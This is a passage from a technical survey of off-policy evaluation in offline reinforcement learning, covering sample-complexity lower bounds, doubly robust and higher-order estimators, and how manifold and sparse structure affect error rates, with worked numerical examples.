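The data include the whole pool but not Z, whose reward would reveal the answer. Leaving out Z does not affect the density ratio, because no policy reaches Z. Action 2 is worth twice as much in problem B, but in both problems the same shares of pool records lead to X, Y and Z. Records from the starting state show some planted states, but they help only if those states also appear in other records. This rarely happens when the pool is large, and Foster and colleagues prove that at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples are necessary. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no bound independent of the number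 of states is possible.

The extra coverage, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, causes the problem. If the pool records came only from planted states, the fraction leading to X would be a direct estimate of α.

Real data usually come from running a policy, so they contain no unreachable states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) showed that evaluation can still take exponentially many samples when the data are complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. Its construction bounds the density ratio only for the target policy, at order H³, and again uses a class of two functions.

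Their argument starts from states where both functions in the class take the same values. If states rarely appear twice in the data, an estimator cannot tell these states apart, so it can only merge them and average their transitions in the proportions found in the data. The merged process can behave very differently from the real one.

In their example, each step has three states, and the function class cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2, which effectively merges them. The target policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. At least half the data at every step are in state 3, so coverage is good. But among records in the merged state, state 1 is at least (H − 1)/3 times as common as state 2, so the merged state appears to lead mostly back to itself. With H = 20, the merged process still has a probability of at least 2.7% of being in that state at the last step,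 while only about one record in a million is there.

The required number of samples depends on the density ratio in the merged process, which grows roughly as 2^H here. Jia and colleagues extend the result from separate transitions to complete trajectories by inserting many extra steps at which one action redraws the state at random. The redraws erase almost all information about earlier states, so a complete trajectory is little more useful than separate transitions.

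None of these lower bounds assumes Bellman completeness. The table gives the task and type of coverage for each.

| Result | Task | Coverage | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | evaluation, also policy learning | every feature direction | order (m/2)^H |
| Chen and colleagues | evaluation | every feature direction | exponential in mγ² |
| Zanette | evaluation and policy learning | any data chosen in advance | exponential in m |
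| Foster and colleagues, arbitrary data | policy learning, also evaluation | density ratio at most 16 for every policy | order S^(1/3) |
| Foster and colleagues, data from a mixture of policies | policy learning | density ratio at most C for every policy | smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), up to a constant |
| Jia and colleagues | evaluation | density ratio of order H³ for the target policy | exponential in H |

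### Conditions that restore polynomial sample sizes

Wang and colleagues note that linear FQE needs a number of samples polynomial in H, m and 1/ε when Bellman completeness holds and the data cover every feature direction. For general function classes, completeness can be a very strong requirement. In the planted-state problems, the Bellman update of problem A's Q-function under problem B's transitions takes different values at planted and unplanted states. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for each of the exponentially many (in S) possible planted sets.

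A stronger coverage condition can replace completeness. Foster and colleagues report that Xie and Jiang (2021) gave an algorithm that needs only realisability if, from any state and action, the probability of each next state is at most a constant times that state's frequency in the data. The planted-state problems violate this condition because unplanted states lead to Z, which is missing from the data. Chen and Qi's density assumptions imply a similar condition, with p_max/p_min as the constant. Their smoothness assumptions also let an estimator learn from nearby states, which doesn't help with planted states because they have no useful neighbours.

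Realisability is also sufficient when the density ratio is bounded and transitions are deterministic, because minimising the squared Bellman error then avoids the double-sampling problem. Another option is to use a second function class that contains the density ratio, but the number of samples needed then depends on the size of that class.

The 2026 LSTD guarantee of Amortila and colleagues is the most general of these for linear features, because it needs neither completeness nor a bounded density ratio. Its coverage measure C, which is based on predicted features, equals the mean squared density ratio of the merged process when the features only indicate which merged state the process is in. C therefore also accounts for the kind of difficulty Jia and colleagues identified.

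C is large in the hard discounted problems. One example is Chen and colleagues' construction with γ = 0.9, 30 features in groups of three, and the best possible feature coverage. For a start at the top of the chain, the coverage measure is about 5.8 with the real features, but C is about 89,000. The real feature vectors always have length 1, while the predicted ones grow by a factor of √3 at each level.

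Amortila and colleagues also prove a bound with an estimate Ĉ in place of C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the policy value is at most of order

V_max/(1 − γ) · √(Ĉ(m + log(1/δ))/n),

where V_max is the largest possible value. This bound has no minimum sample size, and users can compute Ĉ from their data and the starting distribution. A large Ĉ warns them that the estimate may be unreliable, although a small one does not show that the Q-function is actually linear in the features.

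## Estimating the policy's average value instead of the whole Q-function

The policy value is an average of the Q-function, and an average can be much easier to estimate than the whole function. If a user could run the target policy n times, the mean of the n discounted returns would have a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one return. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a return lies between 0 and 10, so σ is at most 5. The standard error after 10,000 runs would then be at most 0.05. This bound doesn't depend on the number of state coordinates, because the calculation uses only the returns.

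With off-policy data, the error in the estimated value can sometimes fall as n^(−1/2), even though the L2 error of the estimated Q-function falls only as n^(−p/(2p+d)). When d is large, this usually requires the Q-function, and often the density ratio too, to be very smooth.

### Why errors cancel in an average

In the earlier one-step regression with a million records, ten coordinates and p = 1, the best estimate used about 100,000 cells, and the noise in each cell's mean was about 0.32. This noise is independent across cells, so averaging over all of them reduces it to 0.32/√100,000, or 0.001, which is n^(−1/2).

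The bias may not cancel as well. Let f be the mean reward, w the density ratio, and f̄ and w̄ their averages over the data in each cell. Replacing f with f̄ changes the policy value by

E_μ[w(f − f̄)] = E_μ[(w − w̄)(f − f̄)],

where μ is the data distribution. The two sides are equal because f − f̄ averages to zero within each cell and w̄ is constant there. If w is constant within cells, the bias disappears. If w and f both have smoothness p ≤ 1, each bracket is of order h^p for cells of side h, so the bias is of order h^(2p). In the example this is 0.1 instead of 0.32. If w is rough, the bias can still be of order h^p.

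Smaller cells reduce the bias, and most of the noise they add cancels in the average. The best cells for estimating the value are therefore often smaller than those for estimating the function. Statisticians call using these smaller cells undersmoothing.

### Fitted Q-evaluation at the n^(−1/2) rate

In *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation*, Wang, Qi and Wong (2024) showed that FQE can benefit from this cancellation over many steps. They study undiscounted episodes of T steps, with a finite set of actions and a sieve with K basis functions for each action. Here n is the number of episodes and d is the number of state coordinates. Their assumptions include Bellman completeness and a data density bounded above and away from zero.

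For a fixed T, the error in the policy value is of order n^(−1/2) if p > d. For d/2 < p ≤ d, the bound is n^(−p/(2d)) multiplied by log n. If the density ratios also have smoothness p, the error is of order n^(−1/2) whenever p > d/2. The table compares these rates with the minimax rate for the Q-function when there are four state coordinates.

| Smoothness, with d = 4 | Q-function, L2 error | Policy value | Policy value, density ratios equally smooth |
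|---|---|---|---|
| p = 3 | n^(−0.3) | n^(−0.375), with a logarithm | n^(−0.5) |
| p = 6 | n^(−0.375) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) |

The proof starts by rewriting the FQE estimate as a weighted sum of the recorded rewards:

estimated value = Σ over steps t of (1/n) Σ over episodes i of ŵ(i, t) · R(i, t).

The weights ŵ come from the repeated regressions and depend only on the recorded states and actions. They act as estimates of the density ratio at each step, although FQE never sets out to estimate it. The error then splits into three parts:

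- **Noise.** This is a weighted average of the random errors in the Bellman equation. It has mean zero and size n^(−1/2), whatever the number of basis functions.
- **Bias.** A sieve with K functions leaves an approximation error of order K^(−p/d).
- **A remainder.** Estimating the regression matrices adds an error of order K/n, up to logarithms.

Setting K^(−p/d) equal to K/n gives K = n^(d/(p+d)) and an error of n^(−p/(p+d)), which is smaller than the noise when p > d. For p ≤ d, the proof requires K below about √n, and the bias at that limit is n^(−p/(2d)). If the density ratios are also smooth, the bias is a product, as in the one-step example, and falls to K^(−2p/d). The best number of basis functions for estimating the Q-function is then also good enough for estimating the value.

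If the density ratios aren't smooth, the K suited to regression can differ considerably from the K suited to estimating the policy's value. With a million episodes, d = 2 and p = 4, K should be about 16 basis functions per action for regression and about 100 for the policy's value. Cross-validation chooses K by how well the regressions predict, so it may choose a K that is too small for estimating the policy's value.

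The noise term also determines how the error grows with the horizon. Each reward is at most 1 in size, so a single step can contribute variance of order T². Summed over T steps, the variance is of order T³, so the error is of order T^1.5/√n for a fixed mismatch between the policies. Earlier bounds for linear FQE were of order T²/√n. With smooth density ratios, the order falls to T/√n, because the weights approach the true density ratios and the variances of the steps along the target policy's path add up to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most T². For T = 100, this reduces the error tenfold, or the number of episodes needed for the same error by a factor of 100.

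In simulations with up to 2,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, Wang and colleagues found that the error grew roughly linearly with T when T was small relative to n. Their main plots use one state coordinate and a target policy identical to the behaviour policy, so they do not show how dimension or policy mismatch affects the error.

### Correcting the estimate with the density ratio

A doubly robust estimator uses an explicit estimate of the density ratio to correct the value computed from an estimated Q-function. Let Q̂ be that estimate, V̂(s) its average over the target policy's actions in state s, and V̂₀ the resulting estimate of the policy value. As before, the error in V̂₀ is the Bellman error e of Q̂, averaged over the target policy's visits and divided by 1 − γ. The density ratio turns this into an average over the data,

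E_μ[w·e]/(1 − γ),

which we can estimate and subtract. For a single record, Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′) equals the Bellman error plus noise with mean zero. With an estimate ŵ of the density ratio, the corrected value is

V̂₀ + 1/(1 − γ) · (1/n) Σ ŵ(s, a)[r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)].

If ŵ and Q̂ come from separate data, the expected error of this estimate is

E_μ[(w − ŵ)e]/(1 − γ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this is at most ‖ŵ − w‖ · ‖e‖/(1 − γ). The bias is therefore at most of the order of the error in the density ratio times the error in the Q-function, and it is zero if either function is exactly right.

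For the machine, suppose Q̂ is too high by 1 everywhere and ŵ is too high by 10%. The true policy value is 9. Using Q̂ alone gives 10, and weighting the rewards by ŵ alone gives 9.9. The Bellman error of Q̂ is 0.1 everywhere, so with unlimited data the correction is −1.1 × 0.1/0.1 = −1.1. The corrected value is 8.9, which is off by 0.1.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived the best possible large-sample variance for discounted problems. When the starting distribution is known, it is

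1/(n(1 − γ)²) · E_μ[w²(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²].

This bound applies to all regular estimators, roughly those whose behaviour does not change when the problem changes by an undetectable amount. Knowing the behaviour policy does not lower the bound. For the machine with a thousand days of data and output noise of standard deviation 1, the square root of the bound is about 2.8, the same as the standard error of FQE. The number of coordinates, d, does not affect the exponent of n here, but it can affect the constant, since the mean of w² may grow exponentially with d.

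*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) proves that a doubly robust estimator attains the corresponding bound for episodes of fixed length. Both estimated functions must converge, and the product of their L2 errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/2), where n is the number of episodes, so it is enough for each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). If the estimate of one function converges to the true function at rate n^(−1/2), the value estimate also converges at that rate, even if the estimate of the other function converges to the wrong function.

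The proof uses cross-fitting, which divides the episodes into groups and evaluates each group with functions estimated from the others. An episode's noise therefore cannot influence the functions applied to that episode. Cross-fitting also removes the need to limit the complexity of the function class, so the theorem covers flexible machine-learning methods that reach the required accuracy.

### Dimension as a smoothness requirement

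Suppose the Q-function and the density ratio both have smoothness p, and we estimate each with an error of n^(−p/(2p+d)). The product of the errors is

n^(−2p/(2p+d)),

which is at most n^(−1/2) when p ≥ d/2. Kallus and Uehara's efficiency theorem needs the strict inequality. With 20 coordinates, both functions must have ten bounded derivatives. For the robot arm with 18 state and action coordinates, the requirement is nine.

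The two functions need not be equally smooth. If the Q-function has smoothness p and the density ratio has smoothness q, the same calculation gives the condition

√(pq) ≥ d/2.

With d = 20, if the density ratio has only five derivatives, the Q-function needs 20 for the error to reach the n^(−1/2) rate. The curse of dimensionality therefore remains in how smooth the functions must be to reach that rate. When they are not smooth enough, the product bound still gives a faster rate than the one for the Q-function. With d = 20 and p = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^6 times as many records for the value and 10^12 times as many for the Q-function.

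When the behaviour policy is known, the importance sampling weights are exact. Kallus and Uehara point out that a doubly robust estimator with these weights has an error of order n^(−1/2) without any smoothness assumption. However, its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps T, while the efficient variance with density ratios grows at most as T² if those ratios are bounded. A one-step problem such as a randomised trial avoids the exponential growth because it has no long product of weights, and the estimated value converges at n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

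Over many steps, we still have to estimate the density ratio. Kallus and Uehara suggest regressing the product of earlier action ratios on the current state. This is an ordinary regression over the state coordinates alone, but the labels are importance weights. In the machine example, the label on the tenth day is a billion with probability one in a billion and otherwise 0. In a thousand episodes, these labels would almost certainly all be 0, so the regression would estimate a density ratio of 0 everywhere.

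### One-step problems below the threshold

The condition p ≥ d/2 comes from the doubly robust estimator and is not always necessary. In *Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals*, Robins, Li and colleagues (2008) developed estimators that attain the best possible rates for several quantities in biostatistics, including cases where the curse of dimensionality makes a rate of n^(−1/2) impossible. These estimators average over pairs or larger groups of records as well as single records.

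Suppose, in a one-step problem, that patients are spread evenly over the unit cube, the behaviour policy treats some of them with unknown probabilities, and the target policy treats everyone. The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average product of the error in the treatment weights and the error in the estimated response. To estimate this product, we divide the cube into k small cells and look for pairs of patients in the same cell. One patient's residual gives a noisy estimate of the error in the estimated response, and whether the other was treated gives a noisy estimate of the error in the treatment weight.

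About n²/(2k) pairs share a cell, so the noise in this second correction is of order √k/n. Variation within cells leaves a bias of order k^(−2p/d). Balancing the two gives an error of order

n^(−4p/(4p+d))

when p < d/4. For p ≥ d/4, we can set k = n, and both terms are then at most n^(−1/2). With 20 coordinates, five derivatives are enough instead of ten.

The table gives the results for a million records, d = 10 and p = 1, with all constants set to 1.

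| Estimate | Rate | Error | Records needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole function, L2 error | n^(−1/12) | 0.32 | 4,096 times as many |
| Value, doubly robust | n^(−1/6) | 0.1 | 64 times as many |
| Value, with the correction from pairs | n^(−2/7) | 0.02 | 11 times as many |
| Value, by running the target policy | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 4 times as many |

The correction from pairs divides the million records among about 370 million cells, so nearly all the cells are empty. Only about 1,300 pairs of patients share a cell, but these pairs reduce the error fivefold. The calculation assumes that the distribution of patients is known, and an estimator that must also learn it needs further assumptions.

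These estimators require a bounded density ratio. *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the minimax error for one-step problems where the ratio is unbounded. In one example, the state x lies between 0 and 1 and the ratio grows as (1 − x)^(−α) near x = 1. For α < 1, the ratio has a finite mean square and the mean squared error falls as 1/n. For α > 1, the error falls as n^(−3/(α+2)).

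The largest bump that can go undetected explains this exponent for functions with a bounded mean square slope. A bump of width h next to x = 1 can have height √h, so it can change the value by h^(3/2). About nh^(α+1) records fall on the bump, which is too few to detect it if nh^(α+2) is below 1. The widest undetectable bump therefore has h = n^(−1/(α+2)), and the squared change in value is h³ = n^(−3/(α+2)). In simulations with α = 2, Mou and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.76, close to the predicted −0.75.

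Their estimator is a kernel regression that does not use the behaviour policy, yet its error matches a lower bound that holds even for estimators that know the policy. It also does not need the density ratio to be smooth. A Sobolev class is one of their kernel classes when p > d/2, so in a one-step problem with a bounded density ratio, this much smoothness in the mean reward is enough for an n^(−1/2) error rate, given their regularity conditions. The stronger condition p > d, used for FQE when the density ratio is not assumed to be smooth, may therefore be a limitation of the proof.

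The one-step lower bounds also apply to problems with many steps, since γ = 0 is a special case. The estimators that match these bounds in one step do not automatically do so over many steps, because the density ratio then depends on unknown transitions. Wang and colleagues' theorems for FQE require p > d/2, and Kallus and Uehara's product condition leads to the same limit when both functions are equally smooth. Neither analysis shows whether the one-step rates can be achieved over many steps when p is below d/2.

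### Value estimation without an accurate reward model

Two papers from 2026 study one-step problems in which an estimator can avoid recovering the mean reward as a function of all d coordinates. Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, replaces the context, meaning the recorded state, with the probability that the behaviour policy gave to the chosen action. Let m(a | x) be this probability and π(a | x) the target policy's probability. The method estimates

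f(u) = the mean of π(a | x)·r among cases where m(a | x) = u,

which is a regression on one variable however many coordinates x has. The policy value is the sum of f(m(a | x)) over all actions, averaged over contexts. This works because, among contexts with the same value of m(a | x), whether the behaviour policy chose action a is unrelated to the context or the reward.

For K actions and a function f with q derivatives, Zhu proves an error of order K·n^(−q/(2q+1)). With q = 2 this is K·n^(−2/5), which doesn't depend on d but is slower than n^(−1/2). The proof treats the error in the average as if it were as large as the error at a single point, so the true rate may be faster. With known probabilities and a bounded density ratio, importance sampling already attains n^(−1/2) in any dimension, so any advantage of Zhu's method would be lower variance at realistic sample sizes.

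Zhu tested the method on nine classification data sets. With the true logging probabilities, it had a lower root mean squared error than importance sampling on eight of them and a slightly higher one on the ninth. The advantage was greater when Zhu added errors to the probabilities. On a letter-recognition data set, importance sampling's error rose from 0.070 to 0.319, while the new method's error stayed near 0.035. If the probabilities are unknown, a user has to estimate them from the context, and the method's error can then depend on the context's dimension again.

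Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, let the number of coordinates grow in proportion to the number of records, n. The reward model's prediction error then may not shrink to zero as n grows. The policy value can still be estimated consistently, because the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and the doubly robust correction is right on average for any fixed reward model.

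The difficulty arises when the same records serve to fit the model and to compute the correction. Suppose every reward equals c, the target and behaviour policies are identical, and the model is a simple linear network after one training step with learning rate η. Each record's prediction then contains a contribution from that record itself. This contribution is proportional to d divided by the number of records for the chosen action, so it doesn't vanish. Jain and colleagues prove that the error in the value approaches

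−ηc(K − 1)·d/n.

With two actions, c = 1, η = 0.1 and two records per coordinate, the estimate remains 0.05 too low no matter how much data there is. The Onsager correction, a technique from statistical physics, estimates and removes each record's influence on its own prediction. The corrected estimate converges to the true value even if the reward model does not converge to the true mean reward.

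In simulations with 2,048 coordinates and 4,096 records, the correction reduced the bias from 0.0149 to 0.0006. The corrected estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.0183, compared with 0.0185 for tenfold cross-fitting with the same model-selection rule, so its main advantage over cross-fitting was a shorter running time. The theorem proves convergence, but without a rate, and it assumes Gaussian contexts, rewards that depend on one linear combination of the coordinates for each action, and a behaviour policy that ignores the context.

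### When the whole function is still needed

A doctor choosing a treatment for one patient needs the difference between the treatments' mean responses for that patient, not the average difference over a population. Gao and Han (2020) studied how well this difference can be estimated as a function of d covariates in *Minimax Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, using mean absolute error. If the difference and the untreated response both have smoothness 1, the noise level is fixed, and the density ratio between the groups is bounded, the error with n patients falls as n^(−1/(d+2)), up to logarithms. An error of ε therefore requires about ε^(−(d+2)) patients.

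Gao and Han's theorems show that the number of samples needed to estimate the treatment-effect function grows exponentially with the number of covariates. Chen and colleagues cite them as proof that learning a policy for two treatments also takes exponentially many samples, but the theorems do not bound the error in a policy's value or the loss from choosing a poor policy. Choosing the better treatment for a patient requires only the sign of the effect, and a wrong choice does little harm where the effect is near zero.

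The difference between the responses to two treatments can also be easier to estimate than either response. Suppose d = 2, the untreated response has smoothness 0.5, and the difference has smoothness 1. Estimating the two responses separately gives an error of order n^(−1/6). Gao and Han's estimator matches similar patients across groups and discards poor matches, which reduces the error to order n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

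Starting from a single known state does not make the value easier to estimate when states are continuous. The Q-function at that state is the mean reward plus the discounted mean of later values, and estimating each mean is a regression at one point. Few records lie near that point, so the error shrinks at the slow rate for estimating a function of d coordinates. Results that achieve the n^(−1/2) rate require a starting distribution and a target policy that spread visits enough to keep the density ratio from becoming too large. A deterministic target policy with continuous actions usually fails this condition.

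A confidence interval for the policy value needs only the standard error of one average. A confidence band for the Q-function must contain it at every state and action simultaneously, so the band's width depends on the sup-norm error. With a million records, d = 10, p = 6 and constants set to 1, the sup-norm error is about 0.05, compared with a standard error of 0.001 for the value.

Improving a policy state by state requires comparing the Q-values of different actions. Suppose an estimate is wrong for only one action, whose value it puts too high by 1 in half the states and too low by 1 in the other half. The estimate's average may be exactly right, but it can rank the actions wrongly wherever their true values differ by less than 1.

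Choosing among a limited set of complete policies requires only an accurate value estimate for each candidate. For one-step decisions, Chen and colleagues search a class of neural-network policies for the one with the highest doubly robust value estimate. The search can select a policy whose value was overestimated by chance, so a larger class of policies requires more data.

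## Low-dimensional structure and what experiments show

The minimax lower bound describes the worst case over all smooth functions of d coordinates, including functions that vary independently in each small cell of the space. Many real Q-functions are simpler. A camera image may contain thousands of numbers that depend on only a few positions and angles, and a medical record may list hundreds of measurements of which only a few affect the outcome. In such cases, the Q-function is easier to estimate than a worst-case smooth function of all D recorded coordinates, where D is the ambient dimension.

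### Many coordinates, few parameters

Ji and colleagues assume that all state-action pairs lie on a manifold, a smooth surface of d dimensions inside a D-dimensional space. Their example is Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. A picture of it can have 200 by 300 pixels, but the simulator represents the robot with 24 numbers. Chen and colleagues point out that many images show the same object shifted, rotated or projected differently, and only a few parameters are needed to describe these changes.

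The cell-averaging argument from ordinary regression shows why the intrinsic dimension d sets the rate. The D-dimensional cube divides into h^(−D) cells of side h, but the surface passes through only about h^(−d) of them, and the rest never contain a record. Each occupied cell holds about nh^d of the n records, so balancing bias and noise as before gives a rate of n^(−p/(2p+d)).

This works only if points that are close together in the large space are also close along the surface. The theorem therefore depends on the surface's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle's reach is its radius. If a surface folds back so that two sheets lie 0.02 apart, its reach is at most 0.01, and a cell wider than the gap would average the values of unrelated states.

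For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Ji and colleagues prove that FQE with convolutional networks has an expected error in the policy value of at most

C · κ · H² · K^(−p/(2p+d)) · (log K)^(5/2).

Here K is the number of independent transitions for each step, and κ is the mismatch multiplier based on the restricted chi-square divergence. Extra pixels need not increase the mismatch, because if no two states look alike, the density ratio between the target policy's visits and the data is the same for the images as for the underlying states.

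*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to data that contain people's choices between state-action pairs instead of rewards. They assume that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Adding a constant to every reward would not change these probabilities, so they set one option's reward to 0 to fix the level. Their method fits a reward network to the choices by maximum likelihood and then runs FQE with the fitted rewards. If the reward function is smooth enough, the error bound nearly matches the one for observed rewards and depends mostly on the intrinsic dimension.

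### How a network adapts to an unknown surface

The user does not have to tell the network where the surface lies. The proof by Ji and colleagues describes one network that would approximate the Q-function well:

1. Cover the surface with balls whose radius is less than half the reach, so that the surface is nearly flat within each ball. Smooth weights divide the Q-function among overlapping balls.
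2. In each ball, project the input onto the d-dimensional plane that touches the surface at the centre. This is a linear map, which a single layer can compute.
3. Approximate that ball's share of the Q-function by N splines in d variables, with an error of order N^(−p/d).
4. Multiply the result by a switch that is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside, and add up the results for all the balls. The switch needs only the squared distance from the input to the ball's centre.

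In each round, FQE searches all networks of a given size for the one with the smallest squared error, rather than building this network directly. Because that class contains a good approximation, the best-fitting network is also accurate given enough data. However, the size prescribed by the theory grows as K^(d/(2p+d)), so choosing it requires knowing d and p. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

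### Where the ambient dimension still matters

The constant C contains the factor D^(3p/(2p+d)). Together with the rate, this makes the bound proportional to

(D³/K)^(p/(2p+d)),

so K must grow as D³ to keep the bound fixed. Doubling an image's height and width multiplies D by four and the required K by 64. This growth is polynomial instead of exponential, but for an image of 18,000 numbers D³ is about 6 × 10^12.

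Ji and colleagues also prove a version for fully connected networks, whose constant depends only on log D but whose rate has an additional term of √(D/K). If we ignore constants and logarithms, this term is the larger of the two until K reaches about D^((2p+d)/d). For p = 2, d = 4 and the same image, that is about 3 × 10^8 transitions per step.

The shape of the surface matters too. The number of balls in the proof is roughly the surface area divided by r^d, where r is the radius of each ball. Halving the reach can therefore multiply the number of balls by 2^d, which is about a thousand for a ten-dimensional surface.

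Images from a simulator are the most plausible case of low-dimensional structure, since a few internal numbers determine every pixel. But a pixel changes abruptly when an object's edge crosses it, so the surface the images lie on may have kinks. A real camera adds noise to every pixel, which moves the images off the surface in up to D directions. The intrinsic dimension is also not always small. Bipedal Walker has 24 parameters, and for p = 2 the earlier sample-size formula gives 10^14 records for an error of 0.1, before counting any action coordinates.

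The Bellman operator, which turns a candidate f into r + γPf, cannot raise the intrinsic dimension as long as the next state and the target policy's action stay on the surface, because the result is then also a function on the surface. The result can be less smooth than f, but Ji and colleagues rule this out by assuming a form of Bellman completeness.

Data can be used to roughly check the dimension. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of records within distance r of a point grows as r^d, so doubling r multiplies the count by 2^d. For d = 4 this is a factor of 16, which can be detected in a modest data set. For d = 20 the factor is about a million, so detecting the growth around even one point would take more than a million records. The count also does not measure the smoothness of the Q-function.

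### Evaluating CartPole from images

Ji and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, whose internal state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity). The estimator received colour images made up of either 18,000 numbers (3 × 40 × 150) or 4,500 (3 × 20 × 75). Episodes lasted 100 steps, and the target policy's true value was about 65.2. The data came either from the target policy or from a mixture of 80% target policy and 20% uniformly random actions. The table gives the mean estimate and standard deviation over five random seeds.

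| K | Target policy's data, 18,000 numbers | Target policy's data, 4,500 numbers | Mixed data, 18,000 numbers | Mixed data, 4,500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 64.6 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 2.8 | 60.0 ± 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 66.0 ± 1.3 | 66.5 ± 1.7 | 67.0 ± 1.8 | 68.0 ± 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 65.1 ± 1.0 | 65.1 ± 1.2 | 65.0 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 2.0 |

Resolution made little difference to the error. With p = 2 and d = 4, the factor involving D allows the error to be 2.8 times as large at the higher resolution, so the theorem probably overstates the effect of extra pixels. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two networks also differed in filter size, stride and learning rate.

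The experiment provides little evidence about the exponent. With K = 20,000, the same p and d, and constants and logarithms left out, the bound is about 840, although no policy can earn more than 100 in this task. Quadrupling K reduced the standard deviations by 37% to 50%. The reduction would be 29% at a rate of K^(−1/4) and 50% at K^(−1/2), but five seeds are too few to distinguish between them. The faster rate would not be surprising, because the policy value is an average.

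The data also made estimation easier than usual. To make the transitions independent, Ji and colleagues ran K new episodes for each of the 100 steps and kept one transition per episode, so the largest experiment used two million episodes. In the mixed data, the target policy's probability of an action was never more than 1.25 times the behaviour policy's. Finally, a single still frame shows position and angle but not the two velocities. Unless each image combined several frames, the estimator received only two of the four state coordinates, and its inputs did not form a Markov process.

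### Choosing a few features from many

A Q-function can also be simple because most recorded variables are irrelevant to it. *Sparse Feature Selection Makes Batch Reinforcement Learning More Sample Efficient* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2020) studies this for linear features. The user supplies m features, possibly more than the number of records, without knowing which s of them matter.

They assume that the transition probabilities have the form

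P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ_k(s, a) ψ_k(s′),

where the sum runs over the s relevant features. The expected value of any function at the next state is then a weighted sum of the same s features. The Bellman operator therefore preserves the structure, which excludes the exponential lower bounds for linear features. The reward function is known in their setting, so only the transitions have to be learned.

The method is FQE with the Lasso, which is regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty sets small coefficients exactly to zero. Each round uses a separate group of episodes. The error bound depends on s and on how well the data distinguish small sets of features, but it contains no power of m.

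The number of irrelevant features, m, has so little effect because the largest coefficient due to noise is only about √(2 log m) standard errors from zero. That is 3.0 standard errors for a hundred features and 5.3 for a million. A relevant feature can stand out equally well in both cases if the larger problem has three times as many records.

The Lasso shrinks the relevant coefficients as well, and this bias can build up over the rounds. Hao and colleagues therefore propose a second estimator, which selects features with a related penalty and then runs ordinary FQE on those features. Its error depends on the policy mismatch in the selected features only. In the earlier example with 50 normal coordinates that each shift by half a standard deviation, the mismatch factor for linear functions was 13.5. If only three coordinates matter and the method selects them, the factor is 1 + 0.25 × 3 =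 1.75. A million records are then equivalent to about 570,000 records without policy mismatch, instead of 74,000. The guarantee requires the relevant features to have effects large enough to detect.

### Sparse additive Q-functions

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, replace linear features with unknown smooth functions. With D state variables and two actions, their model is

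Q(x, a) = α_a + q_(1,a)(x₁) + … + q_(D,a)(x_D),

where all but d₀ of the variables have component functions equal to zero. Each action has its own functions, so the effect of an action can vary with every variable. The model excludes interactions, such as a product of two state variables.

The estimator represents each component function with L splines, so it has 2(DL + 1) coefficients. With D = 100 variables and L = 8, this is 1,602 coefficients, but 20 trajectories of 20 steps contain only 400 transitions. LSTD, which sets the projected Bellman error to zero, would then have infinitely many solutions.

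Zhao and colleagues choose among the candidates with a group-Dantzig estimator. For each variable and action, they multiply the temporal-difference residuals, r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a), by the L corresponding splines and average over the data. LSTD would require all these averages to be zero. The group-Dantzig estimator only requires each group of L averages to have length at most λ, a tolerance set to cover the noise. Among all coefficients that satisfy this requirement, it selects those with the smallest sum

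‖β₁‖ + ‖β₂‖ + … + ‖β_(2D)‖,

where β_k contains the L coefficients of one component function. Because the sum adds lengths and not squared lengths, the solution usually sets entire groups to zero and so removes variables altogether. The constants α₀ and α₁ carry no penalty. Standard convex optimisation solves the problem in one pass, without the repeated regressions of FQE.

### The restricted eigenvalue condition

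With more coefficients than records, some non-zero functions vanish at every recorded state and action, and no data can rule them out. The theory excludes them by considering only errors of a particular form. The estimate's penalty is no larger than that of the true coefficients, which implies that the errors in the irrelevant groups have a total length no larger than the errors in the relevant groups. For every function f whose coefficients δ satisfy this restriction, the condition requires

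E[f(s, a)² − γ²(Pf)(s, a)²] ≥ c‖δ‖²

for some c > 0. The expectation is over the data, and P averages f over the next state and the target policy's action there. In words, f must remain clearly larger in the data than its discounted prediction one step ahead.

This is a coverage condition, and it severely limits the policy mismatch. In the machine example, it fails for the function that is 1 for servicing a machine in good order and 0 elsewhere, unless γ is below 0.32. Uehara and colleagues' condition gave the same limit on γ.

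Chen and Qi avoided this limit for general smooth Q-functions, but using their factor √(p_max/p_min) here could reintroduce the curse of dimensionality through the constant. Longer trajectories do not help when the condition fails, because they only improve the estimate of the behaviour policy's long-run distribution. The condition is hard to check from data because Pf depends on the unknown transitions.

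### The bound on the value function

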